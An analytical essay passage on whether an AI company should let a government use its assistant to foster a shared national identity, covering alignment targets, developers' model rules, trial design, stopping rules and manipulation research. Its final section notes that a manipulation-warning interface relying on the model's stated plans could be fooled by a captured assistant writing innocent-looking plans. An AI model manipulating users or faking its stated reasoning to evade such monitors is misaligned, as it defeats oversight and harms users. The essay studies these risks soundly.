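The goal of inner coherence could count against the assistant's influence or justify more of it. If the woman with the festivals comes to feel torn between her people and her country, the assistant has increased the conflict between her commitments, but it could restore coherence by encouraging her to care less about the festivals. In Kanwal and Tran's example, a person revises a practical goal, earning more money, because it has started to undermine the family it was meant to support. They don't say what a person should revise when two identities conflict.

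They also concede that comparing people with how they would have developed without the system makes sense for limiting manipulation, but not when their existing preferences involve discrimination or violence. Intervention may then be necessary to protect people's agency, which helps the government's case. This exception applies at least to the few hundred people in the invented country who are prepared to attack a market. It is less clear that it applies to the other ten million, and somebody would have to decide which attachments count as harmful.

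The caps and budgets would also be valuable as vetoes, since a company that had to publish them would at least have to say how much influence it considered acceptable. But they don't establish whether the nation is a good thing to influence people toward.

### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two coauthors argue more radically that developers shouldn't align AI with preferences at all, whether a user's or humanity's. They propose that a system should instead meet standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

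People already judge each other this way. A translator has to translate accurately and keep her client's confidences, and he can complain if she doesn't. Nobody expects her to work out which of his possible future selves deserves her loyalty. Two hostile families who go to a mediator expect her to press them toward an agreement, though it would be outrageous for a translator to do so.

On this view, the government is asking the company to give a mediator's aims to an assistant that people use for translation, secretarial work or tutoring. The company could instead offer a separate mediator for people to use when they want one, and let the everyday assistant keep helping with ordinary tasks such as writing wedding speeches.

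The weakness of this approach is that people can disagree about what the assistant's role is. Officials could argue that an assistant used by a whole country has civic duties, as a public broadcaster does, including holding the country together. Requiring both groups to agree on the role would prevent the majority from imposing its answer, but they may never agree. Until they do, it is probably safest for the assistant to start with what users already expect and help with whatever they ask for.

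### What wiser citizens would want

Another reply is that the system should serve the values people would have if they were better informed and had thought harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed a version of this in 2004, called "coherent extrapolated volition". This objective would let the assistant disregard both the citizen's anger after the attack and any effect the reframing had on him.

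Carroll and colleagues class this as a privileged reward, with the wiser outlook as θ*. Someone still has to decide what counts as wisdom, and for group identity that choice determines the result. A designer who admires Sen would expect a wise citizen to weigh many memberships and let none dominate, while one who admires Miller might expect her to value her nationality. There may also be no way for a real person to reach the wiser outlook, in which case nobody could check the prediction by asking her.

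Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that any fixed target, whether preferences, principles or idealized values, will eventually fail. On this view, records of what people choose can't establish what they ought to want, important values conflict and can't be measured on a common scale, and AI changes the world until the original description no longer fits. For example, a developer may train an assistant to get users' consent, defined as explicit approval. If the assistant then builds so much trust that users approve things they would once have refused, it still has their consent by that definition, but their approval no longer protects them.

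Spizzirri concludes that the target should keep being revised in response to the process it governs. That is sensible for most purposes, but here the company would be updating the target from users whom its assistant has already influenced. Fixing the target instead risks locking people into the views they held on the first day.

The company can avoid the worst of this by leaving identity out of the objective. It should train the everyday assistant to be accurate and to help with the task at hand, without rewarding it for strengthening or weakening anyone's sense of national identity. It should also not train the assistant to lower users' measured hostility, because training would reinforce whatever lowers that measure, which could include turning both groups against foreigners.

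For users who opt in, the objective could be the purpose each wrote down when signing up, within published limits on influence. This is close to initial reward and has the same risk of lock-in, so users need to be able to rewrite their purpose or stop at any time.

### What developers' own rules allow

The largest developers publish documents describing how their models should behave or which risks they will guard against. None of the four documents below settles the invented case, but each would lead a developer to argue differently with a government that made such a request.

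The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rests on five values, one of which is facilitating human agency. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns models against deciding for themselves what a person truly wants or which future a society ought to pick. The model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its guess about what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. This rules out acting on people's idealized values without asking them.

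OpenAI also doesn't want its models to adopt peace as their own mission. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that models should follow a chain of command rather than pursue that goal independently. Otherwise OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone. This keeps a model from deciding on its own to reshape group identities, but a customer above the user in the chain could still order it to.

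OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) details the chain of command, and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left it fundamentally the same. Rules at the "root" level come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from developers, who build products on OpenAI's models, and then instructions from users. So a government's power over the model depends on where the government ranks in this order.

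If a government asks OpenAI to change ChatGPT for its citizens, OpenAI has promised to be open about significant changes to its own products, including those due to local laws, especially where human rights could be at stake. It has also promised that adapting a product to a country will not override any of its rules above the weakest level, except to comply with the law. A request without legal force should therefore fail or become public, while a law might succeed in forcing the change, though citizens should at least hear about it.

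If the government instead builds its own national assistant on OpenAI's model, it becomes a developer and its instructions outrank the user's. OpenAI encourages developers to be equally transparent but doesn't require it. That leaves OpenAI's "red line", which applies everywhere, against using the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged in 2026. The government would reply that calling citizens "one people" isn't manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, so the red line might not stop the government.

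Vague instructions add another difficulty. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent. If a government told a model to favor the shared identity, the model would have to judge how far the government meant it to do so in a wedding speech.

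Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts more weight on the model's character than on rules. Under it, Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. It also includes a rule of thumb that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The undisclosed version of the proposal clearly fails this test.

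A government that built a service on Claude would be what Anthropic calls an operator. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against users' interests. The government would say that peace is in everyone's interest, so the dispute would be about whether the woman's interests include her festivals. The constitution also tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, and it treats concealment as a sign of illegitimacy. Claude would therefore have a second reason to resist a secret request from a state.

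Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above a model's capability and autonomy, and above finishing a task. Such priorities protect people against a system that disobeys, but in the invented case the danger is that the system will obey the human officials who want to reshape the minority's identity.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has included a threshold for harmful manipulation since September 2025. A model reaches it if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. The threshold applies to a model's capabilities and triggers extra safeguards, but it doesn't determine which customers may ask for what. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations in how people sort each other into groups would probably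 fall far below the threshold, even across ten million adults.

These documents protect users most when someone tries to influence them secretly, or when the model itself decides to improve them. They are less clear about a government that openly uses its position as a customer to influence them. OpenAI could close much of that gap with a rule that the model doesn't try to change a user's group identity unless that user has asked it to. The rule should be set at the system level, where developers can't override it. Other AI companies could adopt an equivalent. A ministry could still build and advertise an AI mediator, but each citizen would have to switch it on.

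## Running a trial and knowing when to stop

Even if the opt-in version has passed every earlier judgment, nobody knows whether it works, because no one has tested an assistant that talks about a shared nation in a country where neighbors have just been killing each other. The closest evidence is *Strengthening intergroup social cohesion in fragile situations* (Sonnenfeld, Doherty and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed 24 studies of peace programs in low- and middle-income countries with recent, ongoing or threatened violence. Most effects were positive but small, and some programs did harm. A truth and reconciliation program in Sierra Leone raised trust but worsened participants' depression and post-traumatic stress. Radio dramas helped in several countries after the fighting had ended, but the one studied during a conflict had mostly null or negative effects.

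The company should therefore begin with a few thousand volunteers and assume that it might hurt some of them.

### Telling people what they are joining

The consent form could say: "The government asked for this setting because it hopes fewer people will be killed. It may change how much your own group matters to you." Officials would probably want to cut the second sentence, but without it people can't know what they are agreeing to.

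Under the American Political Science Association's *Principles of Ethics for Human Subjects Research and Guidance*, researchers should tell participants a study's general purpose, its risks and who funds it. In some conflict zones, people can't judge the risk of taking part without knowing who the funder is. Researchers should also ask for consent again if the risks change, for example after another attack.

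Telling people the AI's aim may weaken its effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 when people saw no notice, and by 13.1 when a label told them they were talking to an AI, which nearly everyone had realized anyway. When people also read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. These people also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign.

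In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) detected no such loss when they told people in advance that an AI arguing against conspiracy theories would try to change their minds. Only 132 people received this warning, so the study could have missed a small loss, but probably not a halving.

The British participants had learned that someone wanted to deceive them. An honest consent form wouldn't say that, because it wouldn't be true. On the other hand, the AI in the conspiracy study worked mainly by supplying facts, and facts can't settle how much a person should care about the nation. It would be prudent to plan for the possibility that openness will halve the effect.

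### What the trial compares

The company should randomly divide the volunteers in two. Both halves get an assistant that gives accurate information about the other group, but only one half gets the new setting, because the trial has to show that talk of a shared identity adds something to accurate information. The control group can have the setting a year later if it has worked and they still want it.

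The default message should present a dual identity, which requires people to give up less and caused less backlash in most of the experiments. For example, the assistant might say that some families remember the country's founding as a victory and others as a defeat, and that all of them are citizens now.

Half of the people who write and test these messages should come from the minority, and they should have the power to strike out a line. This is fairer, and it should also make the program better. Sonnenfeld and colleagues found that programs tended to have larger effects when they correctly identified what was keeping the groups apart locally. A designer from the minority might know, for example, that the main obstacle in her town is the police station.

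Because participants know the aim, some will report warmer feelings to please the researchers. Behavior is harder to fake, especially when it means giving something up. Akbulut and colleagues asked people to commit real money after talking to a model. This trial could give each participant a small sum and let them share it with a family from the other group who lost someone in the market attack.

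The trial also needs to test whether the setting stops people from complaining. Researchers could offer free legal help to every minority participant with a valid complaint against a landlord or employer, and count how many accept. Given the findings from Sierra Leone, they should also measure depression and post-traumatic stress.

Researchers should repeat the measurements after one, six and twelve months, and again six months after switching the setting off. The effects of AI persuasion usually fade, so researchers would learn little about what lasts from a survey on the last day of use. Even this schedule would miss damage that takes decades to appear, as it did after the ban on German lessons.

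### How a falling average can hide a growing danger

A made-up example shows what could go wrong if the program reached the whole country. Researchers score each adult's hostility on a scale measured in standard deviations. Before the program, the average score is 1 among strong identifiers, who make up 20% of adults, and −0.25 among everyone else. Scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Anyone who scores above 2 is hostile enough to worry about, perhaps because they would hide an attacker.

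The program then lowers hostility by 0.10 among the 80% and raises it by 0.25 among the strong identifiers, who feel that their group is losing what sets it apart. The national average falls by 0.03 (0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.25). An official could truthfully announce that the country has become less hostile, even though hostility rose among the strong identifiers.

| | Above 2 before | Above 2 after | Change |
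|---|---|---|---|
| Strong identifiers (2 million) | 317,000 (15.9%) | 453,000 (22.7%) | +136,000 |
| Everyone else (8 million) | 98,000 (1.2%) | 75,000 (0.9%) | −23,000 |
| All adults (10 million) | 415,000 (4.2%) | 528,000 (5.3%) | +113,000 |

The average counts every change equally, wherever it happens on the scale. Most of the 8 million were far from 2, so calming them slightly brings few people back below it. But many strong identifiers were just under 2, so a modest push moves many of them above it.

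The problem is proportionally worse further out. The number of people above 2 rises by about 27%, but the number above 3 rises by about 66%, from 50,000 to 83,000. If the people who commit violence come from the far end of the scale, the average is a nearly useless measure of danger.

The 113,000 is also a net figure, so more people than that may have become dangerous. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that even a perfect experiment usually can't reveal how many people a change has made worse off, because researchers can't observe the same person both with and without it, but an experiment can set limits on the number. In this example, the paper's formulas imply that the program pushed between 136,000 and 528,000 people above 2. The upper figure is very unlikely, because it would require everyone now above 2 to have been below it without the program, but the data alone can't rule it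 out.

### How many people the trial needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (5% significance). To compare two averages, the number of people needed in each arm of the trial is then about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²,

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations.

| Effect to detect | People per arm |
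|---|---|
| A rise of 0.25 SD among strong identifiers | about 250 |
| A fall of 0.10 SD among everyone else | about 1,570 |
| A fall of 0.05 SD, if openness halves the effect | about 6,280 |
| A fall of 0.03 SD in the national average | about 17,400 |

A trial needs far fewer people to detect the harm than to detect the change in the average, so a company couldn't cite cost as a reason not to look for it.

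Volunteers aren't a random sample, so the trial could include too few strong identifiers. A random sample of 1,570 adults would include about 314, which is enough, but if only 5% of volunteers were strong identifiers, each arm would have about 79 and the trial would probably miss the harm. The company should therefore recruit strong identifiers separately, with 250 from the majority and 250 from the minority in each arm. Adding 1,570 other people to each arm brings it to 2,070, or 4,140 in total. If a fifth might drop out, the company should start with about 5,200.

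Even so, the trial couldn't show that the program prevents attacks. If 500 of the country's 10 million adults are prepared to attack a market, a random sample of 5,200 would probably not include any of them. The trial could only measure things likely to be connected with violence, such as whether people would shelter an attacker.

### When to switch it off

Drug trials often include checks partway through, so researchers can stop early if the drug is doing harm. These checks can fail when the harm falls on a small group. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) simulated a trial with 2,000 people in which the treatment harmed 10% of them and had no effect on the rest. A standard check of everyone's combined results stopped the trial less than 20% of the time, even when the harm was a full standard deviation. In the invented country, such a check would be even less likely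 to stop the trial, because the average improves.

The committee in charge should instead check the strong identifiers in each group separately. Halfway through the trial, it would have results from about 125 of one group's strong identifiers in each arm. A common rule for a single halfway check is to stop only if the difference between the arms exceeds 2.37 standard errors (a standard error measures how far chance alone tends to move a result). Under that rule, if the true rise were 0.25 SD, the trial would stop at that point only about 35% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 1.28 standard errors would raise that to about 76%, but each check would then have a 10% chance of stopping the trial when there was no true rise.

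The lower bar seems justified, since a false alarm would waste a few months but missing a real harm could lead to deaths. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly notes that stopping a medical trial for harm usually takes less evidence than stopping it because the treatment is working.

The company should publish its stopping rules before anyone enrolls. They might look like this:

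| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| Hostility among either group's strong identifiers passes the lower bar | Switch the setting off for everyone |
| Minority participants pursue fewer valid complaints, with no sign of fairer treatment | Switch it off for everyone |
| The assistant leaves out a massacre or tells the two groups different stories | Switch it off that day, until the company has fixed the fault and told participants |
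| Someone threatens a participant for having joined | Stop enrolling people in that town and offer the participant help |
| There is another attack on the scale of the market | Pause until each participant consents again |
| Behavior is no better than in the control group after a year | End the trial |

Adam and colleagues point out that researchers can sometimes stop a treatment only for the people it harms. That makes sense for a drug that is dangerous only to the elderly. But here, the company would have to keep a list of which users identify strongly with their group, and it would keep telling some citizens about a shared nation but stop mentioning it to others.

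The people at risk may also be a group nobody thought of, such as young men who have recently lost their jobs. Adam and colleagues' method uses each participant's characteristics to estimate how likely the treatment is to have harmed them, then gives more weight in the check to those most likely to have been harmed. The committee could use it alongside the separate checks on strong identifiers.

### Who can stop it

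Any participant should be able to switch the setting off at any time without giving a reason. Stopping the whole trial requires someone who can see the results as they come in and has nothing to gain from favorable ones.

The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes a committee of this kind for drug trials. The sponsor sets it up, but it should be independent of the sponsor. Its members compare the results of people getting the treatment with those of people who aren't, then recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial.

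A contract should require the company to switch the setting off when the committee tells it to. A recommendation would be too weak, because the government wants the program to succeed and the company wants to stay on good terms with the government, so either might be tempted to ignore bad news. Half the committee should come from each group. Either half should be able to pause the trial alone, but restarting it should require both.

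This would let a few people block a useful program for political reasons. But if half the committee no longer trusts the program, many of the people that half represents probably don't either, and a program to bring two groups together can hardly continue with only one of them.

The committee should also control how quickly the trial grows. The FDA suggests that researchers in short drug trials can pause before raising the dose so the committee has time to review the data. In this trial, 200 people might use the setting for a month before anyone else joins.

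### What reversal can mean

The company can switch off the setting in moments, but that doesn't return its users to how they were.

False beliefs seem fairly easy to correct. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI with its safeguards removed argued for a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Their belief in it rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and used a second AI conversation to correct its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. If the assistant had given users a false account of the founding, the company could probably repair most of the damage this way.

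Preferences may be harder to reverse. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book. When a chatbot pushed sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page. People could then keep their book or take a dollar. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and what the chatbot had been doing, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

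Perhaps they had come to like the book. The same could be true of the woman who has built her life around the minority's language and festivals. If she cares less about them after a year, the company could try to restore her old attachment, but that would mean influencing her identity again, which would also need her consent. The company can tell her what the trial found, show her the answers she received and the reasons she wrote down when she joined, and help her return to her old life if she wants to.

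Some consequences of a trial are permanent. If a participant gave up her daughter's place at a school that teaches in the minority's language, the girl has lost a year there. The consent form should therefore promise that the company will stop when asked, but not that it can undo what has happened.

### People who never enrolled

The tail calculation assumes that the program affects every adult. In an opt-in program, most people who identify strongly with their group would probably never enroll, but they would still hear about it. A man might learn from the news that the government is paying for software to make people feel less attached to their own group, and then notice that his cousin has stopped coming to the festivals. Any anger he felt wouldn't show up in a trial that studied only volunteers.

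Programs may not help people who don't take part, and can harm them. Sonnenfeld and colleagues describe a school peace program whose effects on the pupils' parents were null or negative for every outcome measured. Under APSA's principles, researchers should count harm to outsiders as well as to participants.

If the trial with individual volunteers goes well, the next stage should compare whole towns. The company would offer the setting in some randomly chosen towns and not in others, after representatives of both groups there had agreed. Researchers would then survey residents in all the towns, including people who had refused to join.

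Comparing towns also makes the estimate more accurate. If a quarter of a 0.10 SD benefit spreads from participants to neighbors in the control group, the measured benefit from comparing the two groups will be only 0.075 SD.

Assigning whole towns to each arm requires more people, because residents of the same town tend to resemble each other. If researchers surveyed 40 people per town and differences between towns explained 2% of the variation in hostility, each arm would need about 2,800 people across 70 towns, rather than 1,570 people. Researchers would also need to survey additional people who identify strongly with their group.

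### If a later government takes it over

Even if the setting did no harm, the trial would produce a dangerous record of which members of the minority care most about their group. A hostile government could use it as a list of people to arrest. APSA warns that courts can demand research data and that some projects may need to destroy identifying information. The researchers should store participants' answers without names, outside the company and the government, and delete anything that links them to a person as soon as the last follow-up ends.

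A later government could also change the message. "Two peoples, one country" might become "one people", and then "one people, surrounded by enemies". To make this harder, the company could cancel everyone's enrollment whenever the instructions change, so that users have to agree to the new ones before re-enrolling. The setting could expire after a year unless both halves of the committee renew it. Outside testers could send the assistant the same questions every week, in both languages, and publish any change in its answers.

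The company should keep the change in written instructions rather than train it into the model, because instructions are easier to inspect and delete. A powerful enough government could force the company to abandon all of these safeguards, but doing so unnoticed would be difficult.

Another safeguard is to show users which tactics a model is using on them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested such an interface, called DISARM. After a chatbot's third reply, DISARM warns the user that the chatbot may be manipulative. It then tags each suspect reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When the user clicks on a reply, DISARM highlights the suspect words, names the tactic and explains what hidden aim it may serve. It also summarizes the whole conversation in a format like a nutrition label.

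The researchers had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering people toward risky investments. Their beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. People who saw the warnings also trusted the chatbot's intentions less and thought its advice was more biased.

This is a large effect, but it comes from a single session, and the warnings might work less well once users have seen them many times. Even with the warnings on screen, people showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages. Both groups also trusted AI assistants in general less by the end, after the researchers had revealed the hidden aim. In the invented country, a similar loss of trust could lead people to ignore a true report that a rumored attack isn't happening.

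A more basic problem is that DISARM's flags in the experiment relied on the chatbot writing down its tactic before each reply, where the interface could read it. When Smith and colleagues had a language model look for manipulation in the text alone, its judgments hardly agreed with those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other.

The company runs its own assistant, so it could give the interface access to the assistant's plans. But a government that had taken control of the assistant could have it write innocent-looking plans, and users would see no warnings when they most needed them. Someone the government doesn't control would have to produce the warnings from the conversations alone, and the researchers tried that and failed.
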